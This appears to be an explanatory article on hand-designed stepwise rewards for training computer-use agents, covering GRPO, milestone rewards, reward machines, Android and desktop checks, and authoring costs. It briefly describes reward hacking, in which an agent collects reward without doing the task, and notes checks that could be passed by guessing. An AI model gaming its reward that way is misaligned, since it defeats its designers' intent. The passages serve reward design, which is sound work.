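# Hand-designed stepwise rewards for multi-step computer tasks, and the case for automating them

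## What is a dense reward, and why would a multi-step computer task need one?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the result, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. Researchers use this method to train computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. A designer has to decide when the agent receives the reward. An outcome reward, also called a sparse reward, arrives only at the end of a task, for success or failure, and is zero at every other moment. A dense reward, or stepwise reward, gives feedback at many steps of the task.

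Outcome rewards are the usual starting point for computer tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that use graphical user interfaces (GUIs), Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the typical reward as +1 on completion and 0 at every earlier step, over attempts of 50 to 200 steps. An agent can therefore make a hundred choices and receive a single number for all of them, most often zero.

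### The learning loop on a screen

The vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), mostly from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The book describes learning as a loop between an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. For example, suppose an agent is told to email a report to a colleague named Ana. The task takes six steps: open the mail program, press Compose, enter the address, enter a subject, attach the file, and press Send.

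The environment is the computer and all its software. Its state is its complete condition at one moment, including files and background processes that no window shows. An action is a click at some point on the screen, a typed string or a scroll. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In current agents, the policy is the language model, and training changes its weights. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the instruction until the agent finishes or reaches a step limit. A trajectory is the full record of the observations and actions in an episode.

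The agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. If the email task gives a reward of 1 at its sixth step and γ is 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Discounting rewards the agent for finishing quickly. With γ at 1, an agent that went through sixty screens before pressing Send would get the same return as one that took six steps.

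The agent never receives the computer's full state, only an observation of it, and the two main kinds are screenshots and interface trees. A screenshot is a grid of pixels. An interface tree is the structured list of on-screen elements that software exposes: the DOM on the web, the view hierarchy on Android, and the accessibility tree on desktops. The tree lists a Send button with its type and label, whereas an agent working from a screenshot has to recognize the button from its pixels. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, report that web and Android trees tend to be consistent because most developers use the same frameworks, while the Windows tree is often incomplete. Of the 87 agents in their review, which covers work up to 2024, 35 relied on text alone, although screenshots had become the most common observation by 2024. The reward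 can use information the agent doesn't see. For example, an agent may work purely from pixels while a checking program reads the tree, the address bar or a database to see whether the task is done.

Most of the training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from each situation, and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than that estimate. It also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

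Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and instead samples a group of attempts at the same task. It makes actions more likely if they came from attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely if they came from attempts that scored below it.

### Credit assignment and blind search

An outcome reward doesn't identify which actions earned it. Sutton and Barto trace this credit-assignment problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who asked how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. In the email task, a run may open the calendar by mistake, close it, and then send the message correctly. The outcome reward reinforces the detour along with the six useful actions. Another run may get five steps right and then press Discard, and the final reward of zero counts against all five correct steps.

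Basic GRPO does not separate useful steps from detours. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, every token the model writes in one attempt receives the same score. A detour in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as a useful step. These errors average out over very many attempts, because detours also appear in failed ones, but the averaging is slow when episodes are long.

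Credit assignment needs at least one success, and an agent acting at random may not produce one. If each step offers 20 plausible actions and only one is right, a random agent completes a three-step task once in 20³, or 8,000, attempts on average, and a six-step task once in 20⁶, or 64 million. Hu, Liu and colleagues put the time for one action in a real interface at 0.5 to 2 seconds, because pages have to load and redraw. At one second per action on one machine, 8,000 three-step attempts take under seven hours, and 64 million six-step attempts take about twelve years.

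If the agent learns after each step whether its choice was right, and can try again from the same screen, it needs about 20 tries per step on average. That makes 60 tries for the short task and 120 for the long one, because the tries now add up across steps instead of multiplying. This is the basic argument for a dense reward. It is somewhat idealized, because few designers have the resources to check every step and few programs let an agent retry freely.

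Sager and colleagues illustrate the same obstacle with a flight-booking form that gives a reward only when the agent submits it with every detail correct. They write that random behavior can be enough in simple environments but is unlikely to produce a long correct sequence of actions. Minsky called the result the "plateau problem," in which the agent wanders for long periods with no sign of which way is better.

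Today's agents start from models that can already identify a Send button's purpose, rather than from random behavior, so the 1-in-20 figure is far too pessimistic for them. Longer tasks are still harder for them, though. The table assumes that a task takes 50 steps, the lower end of the survey's range, and that any wrong step ruins the attempt.

| Chance of choosing correctly at each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Chance that all 8 attempts in a group fail |
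|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 53% |
| 99% | 60% | under 0.1% |

Real software lets an agent undo many mistakes (there is usually a Back button), so actual success rates should be higher than these. The figures are useful mainly for showing how steeply success rises with per-step accuracy. As accuracy rises from 90% to 99% per step, the same task goes from nearly hopeless to routine, and much of the need for a dense reward disappears.

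### When every attempt in a group fails

The last column of the table matters because of how GRPO computes its scores. For each attempt *i* in a group it calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The advantage then multiplies the update for every action in that attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the update. An attempt that went wrong at the last click gets the same advantage as one that never opened the mail program. The advantages are also 0 if all eight succeed, but in that case the agent can already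 do the task.

PPO's critic doesn't help much here. If no attempt ever succeeds, the critic learns to predict a return of zero and every attempt returns zero, so no action looks better than expected.

Such groups waste computation and also weaken the rest of the training batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that the loss averages over all trajectories in a batch, so if half of them have zero advantage, the gradient (the direction and size of the weight change) is half as large as the informative half alone would give. In the paper's training of multi-turn agents, about 40% of the batch had zero advantage before unpromising groups were stopped early. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. That correlation is weaker evidence of harm than it looks,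 because a worse model fails whole groups more often, whatever made it worse.

An experiment by Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, comes closer to isolating the effect. They trained two models on web research and on software repair, where one model's attempts averaged 83.7 turns. GRPO with an outcome reward alone raised success by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points over the untrained agent. The researchers then added corrections for all-fail groups only. A stronger model writes a short correction in the middle of a failed attempt, the learner continues from there, and training reinforces the corrections that lead to success. This beat plain GRPO by 2.8 to 9.8 points. Some of the gain must come from the stronger model's knowledge, and the agents used text tools rather than a GUI. Still, the result suggests that models can learn a good deal from all-fail groups that they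 can't learn from an outcome reward alone.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the same collapse on phone screens in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*. They sampled several responses to a single screen and scored each against a reference action, so their agent had feedback at every step. Even so, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% during training. Scores for actions such as pressing Back or ending the task were close to all-or-nothing, and as the model grew more certain, its responses to one screen were increasingly all correct or all wrong. GRPO relies on score differences within a group, so a stepwise reward helps only to the extent that it produces them.

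### The general form of a dense reward

Hu, Liu and colleagues write the ideal reward for a GUI task as a sum of two terms:

R(s, a) = 1[task completed] + λ · φ(s, a, g)

The first term is the outcome reward, which is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. In the second term, φ scores how much the action *a* in the state *s* helps towards the goal *g*, and λ sets how much that score counts relative to final success. Adding such a term to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The survey's formula doesn't specify φ, and some choices are safer than others. For example, potential-based shaping restricts φ so that adding the term doesn't change which policy is best.

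Suppose φ gives a reward of 1 for each correct step in the eight failed attempts at the email task, and the attempts reached 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5 steps. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the attempt that came within one click of success gets an advantage of about +2.1, and the one that achieved nothing gets about −1.4. The failed attempts are now ranked, and training moves the policy towards the ones that got further.

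The weight λ has no effect on these figures because it multiplies both the rewards and their standard deviation, and GRPO divides one by the other. In a group where every attempt fails, GRPO therefore scales the shaping term up to full strength, even if the designer kept it tiny as a precaution. The weight affects how much partial progress counts relative to completion only when a group contains both successes and failures.

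The survey sorts rewards for GUI agents into three kinds by where the score comes from. Rule-based rewards are programs that read structured evidence, such as the interface tree, the web address or the boundaries of a button. They take little compute and a person can inspect them, but each covers only the tasks its author had in mind. Learned rewards come from functions whose parameters are trained alongside the policy. Model-judged rewards come from a general language or vision model that evaluates the agent's work. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, can be of this kind. Model judges can handle requests too vague for a rule, but they may mark a failed task as successful.

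These kinds of reward can overlap. The survey lists one system, GUI-G², under both rule-based and learned rewards. GUI-G² replaces the usual hit-or-miss score for a click with a bell-shaped one that falls with distance from the center of the target, and it widens the bell for larger targets. The survey calls this reward dense too, but it is dense in space, meaning that it grades how close a single click was. It doesn't measure whether the click was a sensible step at that point in a long task, as a dense reward in the sense defined above would.

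Hu, Liu and colleagues call φ "notoriously difficult" to design. Learning stalls if the agent gets too little feedback, but too much can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without achieving what the designer wanted. A designer who writes φ by hand must make three decisions.

The designer must decide which steps count as milestones, the intermediate states or events that earn reward as progress. Even in the email task, the choice is not obvious: opening the mail program is necessary but shows little progress, and the agent may attach the file before or after it enters the subject. Each milestone also needs a completion criterion so that the program can detect it, such as a test that the address field in the interface tree contains Ana's address and nothing else. Finally, the designer must set the reward for each milestone relative to the other milestones and to the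 final success. If the five steps before Send earn 0.3 each and a sent message earns 1, an agent that prepares the email perfectly but never sends it earns 1.5, more than the outcome reward.

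## How is a stepwise reward written by hand?

Shvo and colleagues (2021), in *AppBuddy*, published an early worked example of a hand-written stepwise reward for software, together with the milestones they chose for each task. They trained an agent to carry out tasks in four mobile apps. Their reward pays a fixed amount the first time the app reaches each chosen state, and a final reward when the task is complete. In simplified notation, the reward at step *t* is:

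rₜ = Σᵢ cᵢ · 1[milestone i reached for the first time at step t] + C · 1[task completed at step t]

Here cᵢ is the reward for milestone *i* and C is the final reward. A program can apply the formula by keeping one true-or-false flag per milestone, all false at the start of an episode. After each action, it tests the milestones whose flags are still false, adds the reward for each one that now passes, and sets its flag to true.

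### Adding a Wi-Fi network

Shvo and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the task of adding a Wi-Fi network named "Starbucks." It rewards three states of the phone: the settings screen, the screen for entering a new network, and the list of networks with Starbucks in it. Reaching the third state completes the task. Suppose, for illustration, that the rewards are 1, 2 and 10.

An agent opens the settings and earns 1. It presses Back by mistake and opens the settings again, which earns nothing because the flag is already true. It then opens the new-network screen and earns 2. Typing the name earns nothing because the designer set no milestone for it. When the agent presses Save, Starbucks appears in the list and the agent earns 10. Its total is 13, which before discounting is the same as for an agent that made no detour. An agent that fills in the form but never saves it gets 3, and so does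 one that saves a network called "Starbuck." Without the flags, an agent could earn 1 every time it reopened the settings, and fourteen visits would earn more than completing the task.

The tests check only the phone's state, so the route taken to reach it doesn't matter. If the settings open from both the home screen and a pull-down menu, either route earns the reward, whereas a reward for matching a recorded script would favor the recorded route.

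### Ten milestones for a 13-step task

The hardest task in *AppBuddy* is in an expense-splitting app and takes at least 13 steps. The appendix lists ten intermediate rewards for this task and none for three of the easy tasks. Some of the ten rewards are larger than others, but the appendix doesn't give their sizes.

An example task of the same length shows the decisions that go into such a list. Suppose the agent must create a group called Trip with Ana and Ben as members, then record a $60 dinner that Ana paid for. This task and the milestones, tests and amounts below are invented and do not come from *AppBuddy*.

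| Steps | Milestone | Completion criterion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group form opens | Screen title is "New group" | 1 |
| 2 | Group has its name | Name field contains exactly "Trip" | 1 |
| 3–4 | Ana is a member | Member list contains "Ana" | 1 |
| 5–6 | Ben is a member | Member list contains "Ben" | 1 |
| 7 | Group exists | List of saved groups contains "Trip" | 3 |
| 8 | Expense form opens | Screen title is "New expense" | 1 |
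| 9 | Expense has its title | Title field contains "Dinner" | 1 |
| 10 | Amount is right | Amount field contains 60 | 1 |
| 11 | Payer menu opens | Menu of members is visible | 1 |
| 12 | Payer is right | Payer field contains "Ana" | 1 |
| 13 | Task complete | Trip contains a saved $60 dinner paid by Ana | 20 |

Steps 3 and 5 open an empty box for a member's name and receive no reward. Leaving them unrewarded greatly increases the number of tries needed by an agent that acts at random, although the designer could argue that an empty box is hardly progress and that the test on the member list covers it anyway. With 20 plausible actions per step, as in the earlier example, the agent needs about 400 tries to get two steps in a row right by chance. If each step were rewarded separately and the agent could retry from the same screen, it would need about 40. Opening the payer menu at step 11 is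 no more of an achievement than opening the empty box, but a designer might reward it to avoid another gap between rewards.

Saving the group earns a reward of 3 because a saved group is a more reliable sign of progress than a filled field. A saved group remains after the agent leaves the form, whereas typed text is usually discarded. The final reward of 20 exceeds the 12 available from all the milestones together, so an agent can't do better by reaching every milestone and leaving the expense unsaved.

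A once-only flag records that an event happened, and it stays true even if the agent later undoes the work. An agent that types "Trip," erases it and saves the group as "Trap" keeps the reward for entering the correct name. The designer has to catch the error at a later step, so the tests for the saved group and the finished task check the name again.

For actual point values in such a scheme, we have to look at a game. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes the MineRL 2020 competition, in which agents tried to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. Getting one first requires a long series of materials and tools. The organizers awarded points for each of 12 milestones, once per episode. A log was worth 1 point, planks 2, a wooden pickaxe 8, an iron pickaxe 256 and the diamond 1,024. The 11 milestones before the diamond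 add up to 547 points, so the diamond is worth almost twice as much as all the others combined.

Such a steep scale keeps the agent from settling for the early milestones, but it doesn't help the agent reach the later ones. An agent could earn 99 points before it found any iron ore, and the winning team's agent averaged 72.5 points per episode in the final round, under a strict limit on training.

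### Results with and without the milestones

Shvo and colleagues tested their rewards on 12 tasks that take a minimum of 1 to 13 steps. They trained the agents with PPO on 3 or 35 emulators (software copies of a phone) and ran the agent 100 times after each update to measure its success rate. Without intermediate rewards, the success rate was zero on most tasks.

Three of the 12 tasks have no intermediate rewards, so removing these rewards could have affected at most nine tasks. In those nine, the result is about what would be expected from random search. With 20 plausible actions per step and one second per action, an agent acting at random on 35 emulators would need roughly a billion years to complete a 13-step task once. Going from 3 emulators to 35 allows about 12 times as many attempts, but each extra step multiplies the number of attempts needed by 20.

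The success rates are now mainly of historical interest, because *AppBuddy* predates computer-use agents built on large language models. AndroidWorld, a standard test of phone agents, has 116 tasks across 20 apps. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that five systems had scores of 100% on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard on November 9, 2026, against a human baseline of 80%. Writing a reward for a new app has changed less, because someone or something still has to decide what counts as progress in that app.

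Shvo and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tried potential-based shaping and that it did worse. This method gives each state a potential Φ that measures how close it is to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from state s to s′. The added term doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent may still take longer to find that policy.

One possible reason is that shaping can take back rewards it has already given. Suppose the potential depends only on the current screen and is 0 on the home screen, 1 on the settings screen and 3 on the new-network screen. With γ at 0.9, an agent that moves from the settings screen to the new-network screen gets 0.9 × 3 − 1, or 1.7. Pressing Back then gives it 0.9 × 1 − 3, or −2.1. An action that changes nothing on the new-network screen gives it −0.3. An agent that is still exploring often presses Back and tries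 useless buttons, so its rewards swing up and down, whereas a one-time reward is never taken back.

Results outside computer tasks are also mixed. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) found that shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, in small grid worlds but didn't help in environments with continuous positions and speeds. A footnote about one set of phone tasks is therefore weak evidence against shaping in general.

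### Why paying once requires memory

A standard reinforcement learning problem is Markovian, meaning the current state contains everything needed to determine the reward. A reward given only once breaks this rule. Opening the settings screen earns a reward of 1 the first time and 0 the second, even if the phone is in the same state both times. The general formula for a dense reward has the same problem, because its term φ(s, a, g) depends only on the current state, the action and the goal, which need not record which rewards the agent has already collected.

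In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give a simple example of a reward that depends on history, the simplest in the paper: the agent is rewarded only the first time it achieves a goal. The standard fix is to add the missing history to the state. Here, one extra bit is enough to record whether the agent has already achieved the goal. The bit turns the example's two states into four, only one of which is rewarded. Every method for ordinary Markovian problems then works again.

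The flags in a milestone reward are these extra bits. The program that gives the reward always has access to them, but the agent may not. In *AppBuddy*, the agent's state features describe only the current screen.

In the Wi-Fi example, an agent that has opened the settings for the first time can still earn 12 points. If it returns to the settings from the new-network screen, it can earn only 10, because it has already collected the 2 points for that screen. PPO's critic receives the same screen as input in both cases, so it gives the same estimate. If both cases are equally common, that estimate will settle near 11, which is 1 too low in the first case and 1 too high in the second. These errors add noise to the advantages that PPO calculates from the critic's estimates.

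The harm here is small because opening the new-network screen is the right action in both cases. It is greater when the right action depends on what the agent has already done. For example, a task might require the agent to change a setting in one app and then send a message in another, opening both apps from the home screen. The home screen looks the same before and after the agent changes the setting, so an agent that sees only the screen can't tell which app to open.

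*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a grid world where one agent had to learn up to ten tasks at once. Agents that received stepwise rewards but no information about the current sub-goal learned with difficulty. Agents also given a description of the sub-goal kept a high success rate even with ten tasks. Computer-use agents built on language models usually have a record of their earlier actions in the prompt, which supplies much of the same information. The risk is greatest for agents that work from a single screenshot.

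### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues developed a standard way of writing down a reward that depends on history. A reward machine is a small state machine that runs alongside the environment and keeps track of how far the task has got. Formally, it consists of five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, such as "settings already opened."
- u₀ is the machine state at the start of an episode.
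- F is the set of terminal states, in which the episode ends.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events that have just occurred.
- δᵣ gives the reward.

In the general definition, δᵣ returns a reward function for each machine state, so the reward can also depend on details of the environment. A *simple* reward machine returns just a number for each combination of machine state and events, which is enough to reward milestones.

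The machine never looks at the screen itself. A separate piece of code, the labeling function, examines each step and returns the set of relevant events that are true, such as "the new-network screen is open." For the Wi-Fi task, with the same illustrative payments as before, the machine looks like this:

| Current machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing done yet | Settings screen is open | u₁ | 1 |
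| u₁: settings reached | New-network screen is open | u₂ | 2 |
| u₂: form reached | Starbucks is in the list | end | 10 |
| Any | Anything else | no change | 0 |

If the agent returns to the settings while the machine is in u₂, the last row applies and the agent gets no reward. The machine therefore gives the reward only once without separate flags, because its state records the agent's progress. Unlike the flags, it also requires the steps to happen in order. If a shortcut led directly to the new-network screen, an agent that used it would leave the machine stuck in u₀ and get no reward, even for saving the network correctly. The designer would have to add a transition from u₀ to u₂ for the shortcut.

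Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine ends the episode and gives no reward. A machine can express prohibitions, branches and loops as well as progress. It has a finite number of states, so it can count only up to a limit that the designer fixes in advance.

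The reward becomes Markovian again when the environment's state and the machine's state are combined, so Toro Icarte and colleagues give both to the policy. Access to the machine also lets the learner reuse its experience. After each action, their method CRM computes what the reward and next machine state would have been from every possible machine state, and trains on all of the results. An agent that reaches the office without the coffee gets no reward, but it still learns how to get there for when it has the coffee. CRM outperformed the same algorithms without this reuse in all of their experiments, which used grid worlds and simulated physics.

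CRM requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from experience its current policy didn't produce. PPO and GRPO learn mostly from the current policy's own recent attempts, so they can't use CRM directly. For an agent trained with either of them, a reward machine is useful mainly as an exact record of which behavior earns reward and as a memory that the designer can include in the policy's input.

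### What the designer still has to write

A reward machine for a long task can grow very large. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* that if the agent can complete N milestones in any order, the machine needs a separate state for every subset of completed milestones, or 2ᴺ in total. They call writing such a machine by hand "tedious and error-prone." Ten milestones that can be completed in any order need 1,024 states, compared with 11, counting the start, if the order is fixed.

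Most software fixes the order of some steps but not others. In the expense task above, the agent can't record an expense for Trip before the group exists, but it can fill in the title, amount and payer in any order. Those three fields alone allow eight combinations of filled and empty. Levina and colleagues shorten the designer's work by having a program build the full machine from a counter of the remaining subtasks. Flags are another short notation, because ten true-or-false variables represent all 1,024 combinations without anyone listing them. Neither notation by itself makes the task easier to learn, since the agent may still have to learn what to do in each combination.

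Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) note in *RM-VLM* that people usually have to make both a reward machine and its labeling function by hand. They tested whether models could supply both in a grid world, a simulated robot workspace and a 3D game, but not on computer tasks. From descriptions in ordinary language, a language model wrote machines equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 runs. When it also received the experts' list of events, it succeeded in all 120.

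Labeling was less reliable. Parac and colleagues had a vision-language model judge from images which events had occurred, then used those labels to train agents on expert-written machines. On most tasks the agents did as well as with perfect labels. But on the one robot task that required recognizing a closed drawer and a closed window, they succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% with perfect labels. For short tasks like these, the sequence of milestones was easier to automate than the recognition of them, which caused the largest loss.

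People who write stepwise rewards by hand have to define an event such as "Starbucks is in the list" separately for each app, using whatever text and elements the app exposes. In 2021, Shvo and colleagues noted that intermediate rewards make the reward harder to program, and they called for ways to generate them automatically. One later method for phone agents, described in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), extracts milestones from the agent's own successful runs.

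## What must the designer know about the interface, and how much work does each task take?

The designer has to turn each milestone, such as "Starbucks is in the list", into a program. This requires knowing where the software records the event, in what form, and how soon after the agent's action. Even a simple fact such as "Wi-Fi is on" appears as a switch in the interface tree, a value in the phone's system settings, and an icon in the corner of the screen.

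### Where a program can find the evidence

| Place | Example of a test | What the designer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface tree | Amount field contains 60 | The element's name or its position in the tree | An update can rename or move the element |
| Log messages | Log has a line for a new alarm | The exact wording of the line | Many events produce no line |
| System settings | Wi-Fi setting is on | The name of the setting | Covers only the operating system's own options |
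| Files and databases | Expense table has a row for the dinner | The file's location and layout | Unsaved work doesn't appear |
| Pixels | The word "Saved" is on the screen | What the text or icon looks like | The recognition software makes mistakes |

If the task is a question, such as which version of Android the phone runs, there may be nothing to find in these places. The program then has to compare the agent's written answer with the correct one.

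*AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) describes a general format for such tests. AndroidEnv is a platform for training agents on an emulated Android phone. Android has no rewards or episodes, so a task file has to supply both. The file specifies how to set up the phone (for example, which apps to install), when to end the episode, what to do at each restart, and which signals earn a reward. In the paper's example, the platform opens the Clock app, then gives the reward and ends the episode once the agent has set an alarm. The first release had over 100 tasks in about 30 apps, many of them games.

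AndroidEnv's reward signals include messages from Android's accessibility service, which exposes on-screen elements to programs such as screen readers, and log messages that developers have written into the app's code. If the app doesn't write the log message a reward needs, the designer has to add it. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) object in *AndroidWorld* that this requires editing the app's source code, which is impossible when the code isn't available. The objection applies only to log messages, since a program can read accessibility signals without changing the app.

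### Combining signals with "and," "or" and order

One signal is often not enough. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Mobile-Env*, built a platform that reads five kinds: text on the screen, icons on the screen, the view hierarchy, the system log and the agent's replies. A task file combines them with three rules:

- **And:** every signal must be present. An email is ready to send only if both the recipient and the message are filled in.
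- **Or:** any one signal is enough. A user can turn on airplane mode from the quick-settings menu or from the Settings app, and the two routes end on different screens.
- **Order:** one event counts only after another. The agent must put the items in the cart before it pays.

The "and" and "or" rules form a tree whose leaves are signals. Extra links between the signals record the required order. Both this notation and flags are shorter than a full reward machine.

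One of Mobile-Env's tasks shows why the order of steps can matter even when only the result is of interest. The agent must turn off the morning alarm if it will rain tomorrow and otherwise leave it on. If the test checked only the alarm, an agent could pass by guessing. The task file therefore requires the agent to open tomorrow's forecast before it touches the alarm.

Mobile-Env checks for these signals while the agent works, so it can give a reward in the middle of an episode. Zhang and colleagues found that reading the view hierarchy with Android's standard tool took an average of 2.53 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a screenshot. A single reading can take longer than the action itself, and reading after every action would add about two minutes to a 50-step episode. A test on the final state needs only one reading. AndroidWorld instead gets the view hierarchy through a small forwarding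 app, which Rawles and colleagues describe as efficient, though they give no timings.

### One check, and five ways to break it

Here is a test for the tenth step of the expense task in the previous section, in which the agent enters $60 for the dinner. The app and the field name are invented.

```
function amount_is_right():
    tree  = read_interface_tree()
    field = find_element(tree, id = "expense_amount")
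    if field does not exist:
        return false
    return field.text == "60"
```

The element is the field with the identifier `expense_amount`, the attribute is its text, and the expected value is `60`. The designer has to get all three right. If the app displays the amount as `$60.00`, the test rejects a correct entry. If the designer changes the test to accept any text that contains `60`, it also accepts `160` and `600`. The safest version converts the text to a number before comparing it with the expected value.

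**Renamed or unlabeled elements.** If the developers rename the field `amount_input`, the function returns false on every screen without an error message, and the training record looks as if the agent never learned to enter amounts. Some elements have no identifier, so the designer has to find them by position, for example as the third text box on the screen. The test then breaks when someone adds a box above it. The tree can also be incomplete, as Rawles and colleagues note it often was for a set of small web pages that they ran inside an Android app.

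Software updates can break a designer's checks, so designers usually freeze the software. AndroidWorld installs a fixed version of each open-source app on a fixed version of Android, and sets the clock to the same minute in October 2023 at the start of every task. This keeps the checks working during training, but the agent practices on software that its users may have stopped using. Moving the training to the current version means testing every check again. None of the sources cited here measures how often an update breaks a check.

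**A second valid route.** Suppose the app also has a quick-add box on the group's page, where the agent can enter a whole expense on one line. An agent that uses it never opens the expense form, so it misses the five milestones on that form, worth 5 points in total. It finishes with 27 points, while an agent that takes the longer route gets 32. Before discounting, the reward therefore favors the longer route. An "or" rule solves this, but only for routes the designer has thought of.

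**Loading delays.** Android keeps running while a program examines the screen. If the test runs before the screen has changed, it reads the old screen and returns false. It then passes after the next action, so the wrong action gets the reward. If a message appears for only a second, the test may miss it and never give the reward. AndroidWorld has an option to wait until the on-screen elements stop changing, which makes the reading more reliable but slows each step.

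An agent can fill in every field on the expense form correctly without creating the expense. No test of the form can detect this, because the form looks the same whether the agent is about to press Save or about to press Back and lose everything. The designer has to look for the saved record.

### Screen or system state?

AndroidWorld checks the saved record wherever possible. Its checks use the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets a computer send commands to a phone and read its files, databases and settings. For a task that asks the agent to send a text message, the program first empties the phone's message database so that a message left over from an earlier attempt can't count as a success. After the attempt, it searches the database for a message with the right number and text, then empties the database again.

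A check of the same kind for the expense task would look like this:

```
function task_complete():
    rows = query(app_database, group = "Trip", title = "Dinner",
                 amount = 60, payer = "Ana")
    return number_of(rows) == 1
```

The function doesn't mention any button, field or screen, so it accepts any route to the result and keeps working if the developers redesign the form. It fails if the agent saves the expense twice. A change to the database layout would break it, but developers have more reason to keep that stable because their users' existing data depends on it.

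Rawles and colleagues call system state "much more durable" than the visible interface. They didn't directly compare checks of system state with checks of the interface, but they ran their agent on a different phone model with an older version of Android. It succeeded on 28.4% of tasks, against an average of 29.0% over three runs on the main setup. If the change of device had broken many checks, the rate should have fallen more. The apps came from the same collection, though, so the result doesn't show whether the checks still work when an app changes.

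Checks on system state are also easier to reuse. One function that tests whether a file exists works for file managers, note-taking apps and media players.

This requires the designer to do more research into how each program works internally. *AndroidWorld* reduced that work by using apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to do more for *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks for computer-use agents. They opened debugging connections to Chrome and the media player VLC, wrote extensions for the code editor VS Code, and in some cases used reverse-engineering tools, for example to decrypt account data in the mail program Thunderbird.

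Some events leave no record in a file or database. Zhang and colleagues give submitting a form as an example of a change that may be visible only on the screen. One AndroidWorld task is to set a timer without starting it, and its check reads the timer's set time from the interface tree.

OSWorld handles unsaved work differently. For some tasks, it saves the open file after the agent finishes and then examines it. This lets the check read the document's contents reliably, but the check can't distinguish an agent that saved its work from one that forgot. The method is also unsuitable for a stepwise reward, because saving a file or closing a program mid-episode would change the state the agent is working in. This is why Zhang and colleagues only observe that state.

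This makes stepwise rewards more fragile than final ones. Of the 11 milestones in the expense task, only two, the saved group and the saved expense, leave a record in the database. If the app stores nothing until the user presses Save, the other nine exist only on the screen. A designer who wants feedback between saves has to rely on the interface tree or on pixels.

A designer can keep the durable checks by accepting fewer rewards. Some AndroidWorld tasks have two parts, such as creating a note and then sending its text to a phone number. The score is the average of two checks on system state, so an agent that creates the note but sends nothing gets 0.5. Running these checks after each action would give a stepwise reward with two milestones.

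### Hours per task

The best-documented figures come from benchmarks, which use hand-written checks to measure agents rather than train them. Xie and colleagues report that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on OSWorld over more than three months, or almost five hours per task. Setting up the starting state took about one hour per task, and writing and examining the evaluation took about two. The rest went into finding tasks and rechecking them.

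Tasks that involve several programs took much longer. The students spent 650 hours on the 268 single-program tasks, about 2.4 hours each, and 750 hours on the 101 tasks that combine programs, about 7.4 hours each. These figures exclude the final 400 hours of double-checking. The tasks also shared little code. The benchmark needed 134 different evaluation functions, roughly one for every three tasks.

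These are all final-state checks. OSWorld gives its reward at the last step, although some tasks allow partial credit. The figures therefore cover one completion criterion per task and no milestones.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with milestones. It simulates a software company with 175 office tasks, each divided into checkpoints worth a certain number of points. Xu, Song and colleagues first described each checkpoint in English and then wrote a program to test it. In one programming task, for instance, the agent earns points for copying the code repository, building the program and starting the server. Most of the tests are short functions, but a language model judges some work that is too open-ended for a fixed rule.

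The work took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 hours, or about 17 hours per task. Xu and colleagues report that some of the more complex tasks took over 10 hours each to design, implement, test and verify. The average time per task is about three times that of OSWorld, but the difference can't be attributed to checkpoints alone, because the tasks are different and the hours also cover creating data and writing the scripts that set up each task.

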